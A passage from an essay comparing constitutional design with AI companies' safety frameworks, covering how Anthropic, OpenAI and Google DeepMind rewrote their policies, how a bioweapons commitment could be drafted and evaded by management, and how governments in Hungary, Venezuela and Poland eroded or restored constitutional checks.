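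The link between constitution length and income is more fragile. In a sample of 70 democracies, after allowing for education, trade, investment and natural resources, a constitution twice as long went with an income per person about 14 per cent lower. Once Tsebelis also allowed for corruption, the gap shrank to about 2 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This adjustment hides part of the effect of length if long constitutions cause corruption, but if corruption causes long constitutions, length may not affect income at all. Tsebelis and Nardi accept that either is possible, since interest groups may get their privileges written into a constitution, or honest drafters may add clauses to keep those groups out.

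A third factor could also explain both. Montenegro (1995) suggested that people's readiness to evade the spirit of the law for their own benefit leads lawmakers to write longer laws and also makes the country poorer.

Tsebelis considers Adam Brown's 2022 study of American states more convincing, because the states resemble one another more than countries do. Brown followed every state except Alabama for twenty years and found that longer constitutions went with lower incomes, higher unemployment, more inequality and less innovation in policy. Constitutional length helped predict later results, but results didn't help predict later length, which makes it less likely that poor economic results cause long constitutions. But Brown also found that the states adopted particularly long constitutions between 1870 and 1900, when people distrusted politicians, and such distrust might have harmed their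 economies in other ways.

### Detail as a way to control officials

Versteeg and Zackin (2016), in *Constitutions Unentrenched*, defend long texts that people amend often. They studied national and state constitutions in democracies and found that most are now open to frequent revision. The drafters wanted to limit the discretion of the officials and judges who would apply the text, so they wrote specific instructions and updated them as circumstances changed. Voters who do not trust the legislature to borrow "prudently" can put a debt limit in the constitution and raise it later if necessary. Several American states did something like this after defaulting on debts for canals and railways in the 1840s.

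Tsebelis replies that if large majorities keep having to overcome a difficult amendment procedure, the drafters locked in too much. He also cites research on Brazil, which amended its 1988 constitution 62 times in twenty years, although each amendment must win three-fifths of the vote twice in both chambers. The executive sponsored most of these amendments so that it could carry out its own policies. Frequent amendment can therefore mean that voters are controlling officials, or that officials are removing obstacles to their own policies.

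These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies address different questions. Elkins and colleagues study whether a constitution survives, Tsebelis studies whether it needs more changes than its drafters planned for, and Versteeg and Zackin study what the drafters were trying to do. A long constitution could last because people keep amending it, even if they find the amending a burden.

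None of these studies can show what would happen if a particular country changed its drafting style, because countries choose their constitutions. A peaceful country whose people trust one another may both adopt an easy amendment procedure and keep its constitution for a long time. Many of the cases also come from unstable countries. The Dominican Republic and Haiti together have had 53 constitutions, about 7 per cent of the world's total. Counting amendments does not distinguish sensible updates from changes made to escape a good rule, which is the distinction that matters most for safety commitments.

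### What a company lacks

Elkins and colleagues describe a ruler who finds a constitution inconvenient. He can obey it, have it amended, get the courts to interpret it in his favour, or set it aside. He cannot be sure of a favourable interpretation if the courts are independent, because the judges may refuse.

A chief executive usually interprets the company's safety principles herself, or decides whether to accept her subordinates' interpretation. She can decide in a private meeting that a risk is "acceptable". Under a detailed rule, she would have to meet the threshold, break it or revise it, and California's law requires a large developer to publish any material revision and the reasons for it. The main advantage of detailed rules in a company is probably that management has to weaken its commitments publicly.

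Versteeg and Zackin's defence of frequent amendment depends on who approves the amendments. Voters can use detailed rules to control officials if they, or representatives they can replace, approve the changes. In an AI company the board usually approves them, and they are often proposed by the executives whom the rules are meant to restrain. Anthropic's nine versions in under three years are frequent by constitutional standards, but no electorate approved them. Shareholders could vote on each new version, but many of them would profit from a weaker one.

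A company therefore needs substitutes for both the court and the electorate. Before a release, an outside reviewer with a contractual right to see the test results could decide what a principle means and publish its reasons. Each ruling would guide the next, so the principle would gradually gain detail that the company had not written. The company could require an outside body's consent for amendments that weaken a commitment, and let the board strengthen commitments on its own. The reviewer, rather than management, should decide whether an amendment weakens a commitment.

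### One promise in three drafts

Suppose a company wants to promise that its models will not help people make biological weapons. Its lawyers could first write the promise as a numerical threshold:

> The company will not release a model that answers more than 60 per cent of questions correctly on a named 200-question test of laboratory problem-solving.

Anyone who sees the score can tell whether the company has complied, but management can influence the score. Suppose a model would answer 62 per cent of such questions correctly in the long run, and each test draws 200 new questions from a large pool. It will score 60 per cent or less about three times in ten by chance. If the company runs the test three times and reports the lowest score, the model has about a two-in-three chance of passing. The company could also test the model without the search tools that customers will have.

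The test can also become outdated. A later model might guide a novice through laboratory work by video and still do poorly on written questions. Or a model might have seen the answers in training, so a high score would prove little. The company would then have a good reason to revise the rule, and it could use the revision to weaken it.

A general principle would cover the video model:

> The company will not release a model that makes it significantly easier for anyone to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon.

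Here management can evade the promise by how it interprets "significantly easier". If it compares each model with the one before, each 10 per cent increase in the help a novice gets may seem insignificant, yet after eight such releases the help has more than doubled. The company might also compare its model with a rival's, so that one careless developer lowers the standard for everyone. Outsiders would see only the company's conclusion that the model was safe enough.

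The lawyers could combine the two approaches:

> The company will not release a model that makes it significantly easier for anyone to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon than it would be without AI. Every six months it will publish the tests and scores it will use to apply this promise. It will not release a new model if the latest published tests and scores are more than six months old. A model that passes every test must still meet the promise.

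The comparison with a world without AI stops the gradual drift. The second-to-last sentence keeps the company from gaining by missing its own deadline, since management could otherwise let the old thresholds lapse. The last sentence prevents the thresholds from replacing the principle.

Management could still evade the combined draft by setting each threshold just above what it expects the next model to score. This would be easy if it had already seen early results from that model, so the company should have to publish its thresholds before training starts. It should also test every new model against both the previous and current thresholds and publish the results, so that outsiders can see when a model passes only because the company raised a threshold.

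| Draft | How management could evade it | What outsiders would see | What would make evasion harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | Repeat the test, weaken the tested version or keep an outdated test | The score, but perhaps not the failed runs | An outside tester that reports every run |
| Principle | Choose a convenient comparison or a generous meaning of "significantly" | Only the company's conclusion | A fixed comparison and a reviewer that rules on the meaning |
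| Principle with dated thresholds | Set each threshold to suit the next model | Each change, with its date | Thresholds fixed before training, and results under the old ones |

The combined draft also makes it easier to decide which parts to entrench. Dixon and Landau, in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, argue that many constitutions make most provisions fairly easy to change and give stronger protection to a few. Tsebelis advises drafters to lock in only rules that are widely accepted and that later generations are unlikely to overturn. Almost everyone agrees that a company should not help people make biological weapons, but experts disagree about which test score shows that a model could provide such help. The company could therefore require an outside body's consent to change the principle, and let its own experts update the thresholds if the reviewer agrees that the new ones still fit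 the principle.

The duty to publish thresholds needs the same protection as the principle. On the invented figures above, new thresholds cost $2 million every six months, but a company that releases two models in that time saves only $800,000 on its own decisions. The duty is worth its cost only if somebody also counts the $2 million of harm it prevents to other people, and a board looking for savings might not.

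## Learning from how AI safety frameworks have been rewritten

A company can keep a principle fixed and let experts update the thresholds under it only if the principle stays useful much longer than the thresholds. The frameworks are a test of this because companies rewrite them often. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which wrote three of the earliest frameworks, together published at least 14 versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

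Anthropic's board, OpenAI's leadership and Google DeepMind's management have the final say over their companies' safety frameworks. Nobody outside the companies had to agree to any of the rewrites.

The first table follows the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The last column of each table gives the most likely reason for the changes: new knowledge about models and tests, competition from other developers, or the burden of complying. A question mark means the reason is open to dispute.

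| Anthropic's version | Added or clarified | Loosened or removed | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 19 Sept 2023 | Promise to pause; detailed safeguards for the first levels | – | – |
| 2.0, 15 Oct 2024 | Threshold for models that speed up AI research | Preset tests; three-month testing interval; narrow limits on the exception for rivals' conduct | Knowledge; cost?; competition |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two research thresholds instead of one | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Knowledge; cost? |
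| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | – | Protection of models against theft by sophisticated insiders | Knowledge? |
| 3.0, 24 Feb 2026 | Risk reports; public safety goals; promise to try to match rivals' better safeguards | Promise to pause; unilateral promise of stronger security at later levels | Competition; cost; knowledge? |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause | – | Knowledge |
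| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust approves outside reviewers | – | None of the three |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel weapons | – | Knowledge |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Disclosure of every redaction in risk reports | Narrower research threshold; full reports go to at least 200 staff instead of everyone with regular clearance | Knowledge; competition? |

The other two companies made fewer but larger changes.

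| Version | Added or clarified | Loosened or removed | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta, 18 Dec 2023 | Four tracked risks; no release of a model above "medium" risk | – | – |
| OpenAI, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Clearer tests of whether safeguards are sufficient | Tracking of persuasion; fixed requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model | Knowledge?; competition |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | "Critical capability levels" for several risks | – | – |
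| Google DeepMind, Feb 2025 | Security recommendations for each level; first steps against deceptive models | Some safeguards become recommendations to the whole industry | Knowledge; competition |
| Google DeepMind, Sept 2025 | Level for harmful manipulation; safety reviews before large internal deployments | – | Knowledge |

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last. The company described ASL-2, which its models already needed, and ASL-3, for models that could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it had trouble specifying safeguards for models several generations away.

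Anthropic made two promises that were supposed to keep this gap from becoming a loophole. In a passage Zvi quotes, it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures. It also promised to set the conditions for the next level by the time it reached ASL-3.

The pause had an exception from the start. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research organisation GovAI, the exception first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic admitted the overall danger and pressed the US government to act.

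The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The exception appeared later in the document, so someone who read only the summary would have thought the promise was stronger than it was.

In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to define each level's tests in advance, saying the promise added unnecessary complexity. In May it activated ASL-3 safeguards while ASL-4 was still largely undefined, a situation the promise was meant to prevent.

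By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to the next research threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework removed that threshold along with the promise to pause.

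### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but protection against theft by state-backed hackers, which the old policy had pointed towards, became a recommendation to the industry.

The most important reason for rewriting the framework was that rivals would go ahead if Anthropic paused alone, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", but it was preparing for a conflict it expected. It cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

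Triggers with severe consequences also discouraged the company from declaring that it had reached them. Williams and Freund explain that if crossing a threshold could force a pause, the people who judge whether a model has crossed it have a strong reason to say no. The February decision on Opus 4.6 shows how much room there was for this pressure to influence the judgment, though not that it changed the result. Anthropic solved the problem by making the consequences less severe. It could instead have kept the trigger as it was and let an outside reviewer decide when a model had reached it.

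Finally, Anthropic said that its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to convince anyone else. It had hoped that a model crossing one would help persuade governments and competitors to act. Uncertain results like those of its biology tests gave others little reason to follow its precautions.

The critics replied that people had relied on the promise. Ruben Bloom, whom Zvi quotes, said Anthropic employees had told him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, the scaling policy became the new reason to consider the company safe, and that policy has now "caved" too. Zvi argues that a company whose promise depends on what rivals do should state that condition prominently. He also points out that the old exception applied when a rival moved first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold before anyone else.

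Anthropic can answer that the policy always allowed amendments. American courts sometimes enforce a promise that somebody reasonably relied on, even without a contract, but a written right to amend makes it harder to argue that the reliance was reasonable. The critics have stronger evidence about what staff said in conversation, since Drake Thomas of Anthropic admits that he and his colleagues overstated the promises.

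People's reliance on a commitment is a better argument for a duty to give notice of changes than for a duty never to make them. Someone who took a job because of the pause could reasonably expect to hear that the company was reconsidering it. Employees saw drafts for months, but Anthropic did not have to give outsiders any warning.

Another criticism is that Anthropic treats the political climate as something it can only adapt to. A reader whom Zvi quotes thinks the company's chief executive could have helped create support for an industry-wide pause by calling one possible and desirable. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

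They still came to accept the new version, though they had first reacted negatively. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest retreat to a promise that the company would break or use an exception to avoid. They also valued the risk reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

The new public goals have produced at least one result. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outside testers it pays. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October. This supports the company's view that achievable goals motivate staff better than remote ones, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success.

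### Knowledge, competition or cost

Anthropic's replacement of preset tests in version 2.0 is the clearest case of a revision prompted by new knowledge. The company's most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve each one in advance. Competition is just as clear a reason for revision when a company names it, as Anthropic did in version 3.0 and OpenAI did in its 2025 clause on rivals' releases.

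Most disputes concern changes that a company attributes to new knowledge but that also make compliance easier. In version 2.2 of its framework, for example, Anthropic narrowed a security rule, reasoning that attackers who wanted a model's help with biological weapons would be more likely to trick it than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it. Both points are plausible, but they were probably just as true when the company wrote the stricter rule. Anthropic made the change eight days before it had to declare that it met the standard, so the cost of complying seems to be at least part of the explanation.

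By contrast, Anthropic made its research threshold harder to reach in July 2026, when it decided not to count a dramatic contribution from AI if other factors slowed overall progress by as much. The company still declared the threshold met four months later, so the new wording did not spare it for long, though a critic could have called the change an escape.

OpenAI's decision on persuasion is harder to classify. It stopped tracking the risk in 2025 because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and reported that OpenAI's own o3 model had recommended keeping persuasion at least as a research category. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. The two companies probably had similar evidence, so OpenAI's change may have come more from a choice about which harms count than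 from anything it had learned.

A rewrite can improve a framework while weakening its promises. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, describes the 2025 version as clearer and more sensibly structured than the old one, but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI mostly didn't say how confident it had to be that its safeguards would work.

Timing helps to distinguish rule changes based on new evidence from those made to avoid complying. A company that has learned something can usually publish the evidence and change its rule well before the rule applies. When it changes a rule shortly before it would have to comply, someone outside the company should check its explanation.

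### How fast the models move

On 5 November 2026 METR published an investigation into how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. Since October 2025, their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

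Benchmark scores are only a rough guide to dangerous capabilities, and outsiders can't fully check the finding. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic's major rewrites of its safety framework came 13 and 16 months after the versions they replaced. OpenAI published its second version 16 months after its first and was rewriting it about 16 months later. The average national constitution lasts 17 years. If a framework goes out of date after a fixed amount of progress, one that used to last a year would now last about six months. A Swedish-style rule requiring an election between two votes could delay a change for up to four years, and in four years models would now improve as much as they used to in more than seven.

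Not all parts of a framework become outdated this quickly. Anthropic wrote its threshold for AI research in October 2024 and had revised it four times by July 2026, but it has hardly changed its threshold for models that help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. This supports entrenching a clear description of harm to people and counts against entrenching a measure of how fast a technology is advancing.

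Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months and never required it to stop anything. If the company had needed to wait a year before removing the promise, it would have stayed in force until February 2027. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic determined, in a filing for its share sale on 10 November 2026, that it had met its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. It based this on what it expected from future models. Under the old policy, Anthropic would then have needed to produce adequate safeguards, pause, or invoke the exception for rivals. It might also have been slower to declare the threshold met, as its own argument about burdensome triggers predicts.

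A one-year delay would have done harm elsewhere by keeping outdated tests in use for a year after October 2024, when Anthropic already knew they could miss new risks. This is another reason to entrench the promises but not the tests.

Outside reviews also have to keep up with AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out almost four months after the date it assessed. At the current pace, AI progresses about as much in that time as it used to in seven months.

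### Promises that depend on rivals

A constitution seldom makes a government's duties to its own people depend on how other governments behave. Norway, for example, doesn't stop protecting free speech when a neighbour abandons it. By contrast, the frameworks of all three companies now contain promises or recommendations that depend on what rivals do. In its current policy, Anthropic names three situations where this applies.

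- If it has built or will soon build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay if it has to.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

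Version 2.2 started from strict safeguards and let Anthropic relax them if a rival was reckless. The current version starts from weaker safeguards and tightens them if rivals prove careful or Anthropic has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because the strict safeguards no longer apply by default. If every developer adopted the new rule, each could wait for the others to tighten their safeguards first without breaking its own commitments.

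The requirement that all competitors be careful is also hard to meet. Suppose Anthropic has five serious rivals, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being able to show that its models are safe. The chance that all five can is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The old exception had a similar weakness, because one reckless rival was enough to trigger it.

Companies also hide the evidence needed to apply such a condition. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report partly because revealing what drives the company's progress could help others go faster. If rivals reason the same way, Anthropic will rarely get strong evidence about them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the three situations applies.

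The November determination may have satisfied half of the condition for the first situation, since Anthropic now expects models that meet the threshold. The day before, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The other half requires clear evidence that nobody else is close. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher, so Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it lacks such evidence and need not delay. It could also reach that conclusion because delay would be expensive, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason had led to it.

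French constitutional law has a rare parallel. Article 55 gives treaties priority over French statutes only if the other country applies the treaty as well. For years French administrative courts let the foreign minister decide whether the other country was doing so. In 2003 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this had denied a doctor a fair hearing, and since 2010 French judges have decided this themselves.

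An AI company could copy that solution. An outside reviewer with confidential access to several developers would decide whether rivals' conduct justified an exception. Each exception would end after 90 days unless the reviewer renewed it, so the company would return to the stricter safeguards if the evidence no longer supported the exception.

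## Spotting erosion that leaves the text in place

An outside reviewer can hold a company to its safeguards only while the company cannot replace the reviewer, ignore its rulings or make decisions without it. Governments have done all three to constitutional courts, sometimes without amending the constitution. So anyone who copies a constitutional mechanism for a company can't assume that it works in states.

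### Lawful ways to weaken a constitution

The legal scholar David Landau coined the term abusive constitutionalism for the use of lawful constitutional change to make a state less democratic. In *Abusive Constitutionalism* (2013), he wrote that military coups had fallen out of favour and that leaders who wanted to stay in power were amending or replacing constitutions instead. They packed or weakened the courts and made themselves hard to vote out. Elections continued, so these countries did not become full dictatorships. Landau's later essay *Populist Constitutions* lists leaders in Peru, Venezuela, Ecuador, Bolivia and Hungary who replaced the constitution after they came to power.

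Landau doubts that the usual defences work. Germany lets its constitutional court ban parties that threaten democracy, but a party that will later dismantle the courts may look ordinary when it first wins an election. Indian judges can strike down an amendment that destroys the constitution's basic structure, but a government can get round such judges by packing the court first or by making many changes that each look harmless.

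Some of the changes even look like improvements. Dixon and Landau note in *Healing Liberal Democracies* (2022) that would-be autocrats often borrow concepts and designs from liberal democracies. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele gives an example from Hungary, where the government added judges to the Constitutional Court and let individuals bring complaints to it. The extra judges gave the ruling party control, but the court also needed them to handle the complaints. Critics therefore could not agree on whether the government was strengthening the court or capturing it.

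*Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) describes how elected leaders use their mandate and the law to dismantle the constitution they inherited. They follow the procedure for making laws, but the laws they pass remove the limits on their own power. When critics object to one of these laws, the leaders point to a respectable democracy that has the same rule. Scheppele responds by looking at how the rules work in combination. American states draw electoral districts to favour one party, and Germany lets district sizes vary by up to 15 per cent either way, but each country has other rules that limit the damage. A leader who copied both practices without those other rules could steal an election.

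An AI company could similarly combine in its safety framework one rival's exception for competitors' conduct, another's freedom to choose its own tests and a third's right to redact its reports, and truthfully say that each provision is normal in the industry.

It isn't always clear which changes count as abuse. A government that adds judges, for example, may be doing so because its courts have too many cases. Tushnet (2021), reviewing Dixon and Landau's book on the subject, wrote that their arguments "sometimes are mistaken or overstated", though in productive ways.

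Small steps are also hard to resist. In the invented game with staff and investors, each group lost 3 from a breach and 1 from a joint challenge, so it was worth challenging the breach together. Suppose management splits the same change into six steps, and each group loses 0.5 from each step. Each group now loses more by challenging any single step than by accepting it, so both may accept all six and end up 3 worse off. They would do better to resist at the start, but they would have to recognise the first step as part of a series. Marletta likewise argues in *An Economic Analysis of Constitutional Breakdown* that a constitution can break down through a series of seemingly minor decisions, but the paper offers a model and brief examples, not a test against data.

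### Measuring promises that a government does not keep

A constitution can also be hollow from the day a government adopts it. In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), the legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg used existing human rights ratings to compare the rights that constitutions promise with how governments behave. They counted a violation against a country only if its constitution promised the right, so a government that tortures prisoners scores worse if its constitution bans torture than if it does not. They used the results to identify sham constitutions, which promise much that the government does not deliver.

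Counting only broken promises would be a risky way to judge AI companies. Suppose one company makes ten safety promises and keeps seven, while another makes two and keeps both. The first has three failures and the second has none, although the first does far more for safety. The first could also remove its failures by deleting the three broken promises, without changing its conduct. A fairer comparison would count kept promises as well as broken ones, and would judge each company's conduct against the strongest framework it has ever published.

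### Hungary's two-thirds majority

Before 2010, a single vote by two-thirds of Hungary's parliament could amend the constitution, a rule dating from the communist constitution of 1949. In 1995 parliament added a safeguard requiring four-fifths of members to agree before anyone could begin drafting a new constitution, according to Scheppele's testimony (2016) to a US government commission.

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats. Its 263 of 386 seats were enough to amend the constitution but 46 short of four-fifths. A four-fifths rule drafted in 1995 protected the constitution from replacement, but a two-thirds majority could repeal the rule itself. Fidesz did so a month into its term, according to Mandiner's *Hungary is on the Verge of Tyranny* (2013).

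The government then changed the constitution ten times within half a year, according to Kovács and Tóth in *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation*, and cut the Constitutional Court's powers in the process. In 2011 Fidesz replaced the whole text with a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, which no other party supported. Fidesz also lowered the retirement age for judges. Senior judges ran most of the lower courts, so this opened nearly half of the court presidencies at once.

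Fidesz also made its own choices hard to reverse. Hungary's "cardinal laws" need a two-thirds vote to pass or change. According to Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, the Fundamental Law required them in about 35 areas, including family policy and taxation. Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele (2012), in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn*, warned that the party could also place loyalists in long-term posts with vetoes over future governments' decisions.

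One of these vetoes belonged to a three-member Fiscal Council, which could refuse to approve a budget that broke the limits on public debt. If parliament had no budget by the end of March, the president could dissolve it. These four officials, all chosen by Fidesz, could therefore have forced a new election on a newly elected government.

### What became of Fidesz's laws

In April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament, according to eucrim, a European law journal. It needed 133 to change the constitution and the cardinal laws. With nine fewer seats, it would still have had a large majority but would have had to govern under the constitution and cardinal laws that Fidesz left behind. Fidesz had rewritten the election rules to turn a lead into a supermajority, and this may have helped Tisza reach 133.

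Magyar's government amended the constitution twice within three months of the election. In June it barred anyone who had served eight years as prime minister from holding the office again, counting all service since 1990. *Parliament votes* (Debrecen Sun, 2026) reported that this ended Orbán's chances of returning. The July amendment removed President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected, and abolished the Fiscal Council's veto.

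The July amendment also removed many subjects from the cardinal laws, so future governments can change tax policy, the rules on farmland sales and the basic rules of the pension system by an ordinary majority. *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* (Molnár, 2026) quotes the official explanation that the two-thirds rules limited democratic majorities more widely than necessary. The government kept the two-thirds rule for subjects it considered essential to a stable democracy, such as voting rights and the work of the Constitutional Court.

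Hungarian President Sulyok signed the amendment that ended his own term. Xinhua's *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026) reports that he said it violated constitutional principles, but that he had "no constitutional means" to oppose it because parliament had followed a lawful procedure. In August the Constitutional Court rejected challenges to both amendments. According to Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026), the court held that the petitions in substance asked it to review an amendment's content, which the constitution forbids. Fidesz added that prohibition in 2013.

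Tisza used much the same tools as Fidesz. Hungarian and international human rights groups supported the aim of restoring the rule of law, but they objected to removing an office-holder through a one-off amendment because any later two-thirds majority could do the same. ConstitutionNet's *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* criticises the five-day public comment period as too short for a constitutional change. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2026) defended the July amendment as an exceptional and temporary step towards a new constitution.

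Dixon and Landau make the general point in their article that governments erode and restore democracies by the same mechanisms. So the mechanism alone can't show whether a change is abusive. It helps to ask whether the change limits the people making it. The July amendment is mixed by this test. It let the Constitutional Court choose its own president and restored its full power to review tax and budget laws, which restrains Magyar's government as much as any other. But it also set an age limit that removed four of the fifteen judges, including the court's president. In *Hungary's parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026), CMS expects parliament to elect their successors under the existing rules, which gives Tisza the decisive votes.

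The outcome is still open. In September Magyar announced work on a new constitution, with a referendum planned for summer 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *Péter Magyar begins new Hungarian Constitution* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026), gives his deadline as 2030, and in early December the government had not yet published its bill on the drafting procedure. Tisza also wants to make a constitutional majority harder to win, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026). That would protect the new text from Fidesz, and from Tisza too if it lost some of its seats.

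A supermajority rule in a company has the same weakness that Hungary's four-fifths rule had. If a company requires 80 per cent of shareholders to approve a weaker safety threshold but lets 51 per cent change that voting rule, 51 per cent can change the rule first and then weaken the threshold.

### Venezuela's new assembly

Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in 1998, but his party was weak in Congress, which had to approve any change to the constitution. He could not change it through the legislature as Fidesz later did in Hungary, so he called for a new assembly to write a different one. Some constitutions have no provision for such an assembly, so a leader can call one only by going outside them, as Braver (2018) discusses in *Putting "Abusive Constitutionalism" and Populism in Perspective*. Venezuela's was one of these, but its Supreme Court allowed a referendum on the idea, and voters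 approved it in April 1999.

Chávez designed the rules for electing the assembly, and his supporters won 95 per cent of the seats with about 60 per cent of the vote. The assembly then claimed authority over the existing institutions. Before it finished the new constitution, it curbed Congress and began removing judges. Voters approved the new text in December 1999. It strengthened the presidency and abolished the Senate, previously an important check on presidents.

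Voters supported Chávez at each stage, and many of them thought the old parties had failed. But a referendum on a finished text let them choose only between accepting all of it and keeping a system they disliked. His opponents had almost no part in drafting the text.

Companies can get around an amendment rule in a similar way. A Delaware company that can't amend its charter can sometimes merge with an empty subsidiary whose charter lacks the unwanted clause. A company could also leave its safety framework alone and adopt a new document, such as a "governance policy", that its managers follow instead.

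### Poland's captured court

Poland's Law and Justice party won 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house in October 2015. Amending the constitution required two-thirds of the votes, so the party could not lawfully rewrite it alone. *Constitutions* (2022), a chapter on populists in power, contrasts Poland with Hungary and Venezuela, where governments replaced their constitutions. The Polish government instead broke the existing one whenever that was convenient.

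The Constitutional Tribunal, a court of fifteen judges, could have stopped it. The government disabled the Tribunal in stages.

1. The previous parliament had elected five judges just before the election, two of them to seats that were not yet vacant. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the new government, refused to swear in any of the five. The new majority elected its own five, and Duda swore in four of them overnight, hours before the Tribunal ruled that the old parliament had properly filled three of the seats.
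2. Parliament passed a law that required thirteen judges to hear major cases, a two-thirds vote to strike down a law, and cases to proceed in order of arrival. This would have delayed any review of the government's programme.
3. The Tribunal struck down that law in March 2016, and the government refused to publish the ruling in the official journal, a step that it needed to take effect.
4. The Tribunal president's term ended in December 2016. Duda appointed a successor whom the governing party favoured, and she let the three disputed judges hear cases.

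The Tribunal kept its name and formal powers, and no article of the constitution changed, but it became useful to the government. In 2020 it struck down one of the three legal grounds for abortion, severe foetal defects, which had accounted for nearly all legal abortions. The party's members of parliament had asked the court for this change after parliament failed to pass it. *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020) collects more serious examples from other countries, where judges banned opposition parties or removed presidential term limits.

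People outside Poland could still call this a violation. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a Tribunal panel including one of the disputed judges was not a "tribunal established by law".

Law and Justice lost power in 2023, but the new coalition, which also lacked two-thirds of the seats, found the Tribunal hard to repair. Like its predecessor in 2016, it stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings in 2024, arguing that the Tribunal was unlawfully composed. When parliament passed a reform of the Tribunal, President Duda sent it to the Tribunal for review.

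In 2018 Scheppele thought Poland had a better chance of recovery than Hungary. Voters in both countries have since removed the governments she criticised, but Hungary has rewritten more of its inherited rules in a few months than Poland did in the first year after its change of government. This is largely because Hungary's new governing party, Tisza, won two-thirds of the seats. Tisza also had clauses to repeal, whereas Law and Justice had left the text of Poland's constitution unchanged. A company's next board could restore a deleted promise in an afternoon, but it would take much longer to rebuild a review team whose members had left or to undo several years of generous interpretations.

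### Facebook's user vote

In February 2009 users protested when new terms of service seemed to give Facebook permanent rights over what they posted. The company withdrew the terms and promised users a say in future changes. If more than 7,000 users commented on a proposal, Facebook would put it to a vote, and the result would bind the company if at least 30 per cent of active users took part.

The table gives the approximate turnout in all three votes.

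| Vote | Active users | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Votes cast | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | 666,000 | 0.3% |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 270 million | 343,000 | 0.04% |
| December 2012 | 1 billion | 300 million | 669,000 | 0.07% |

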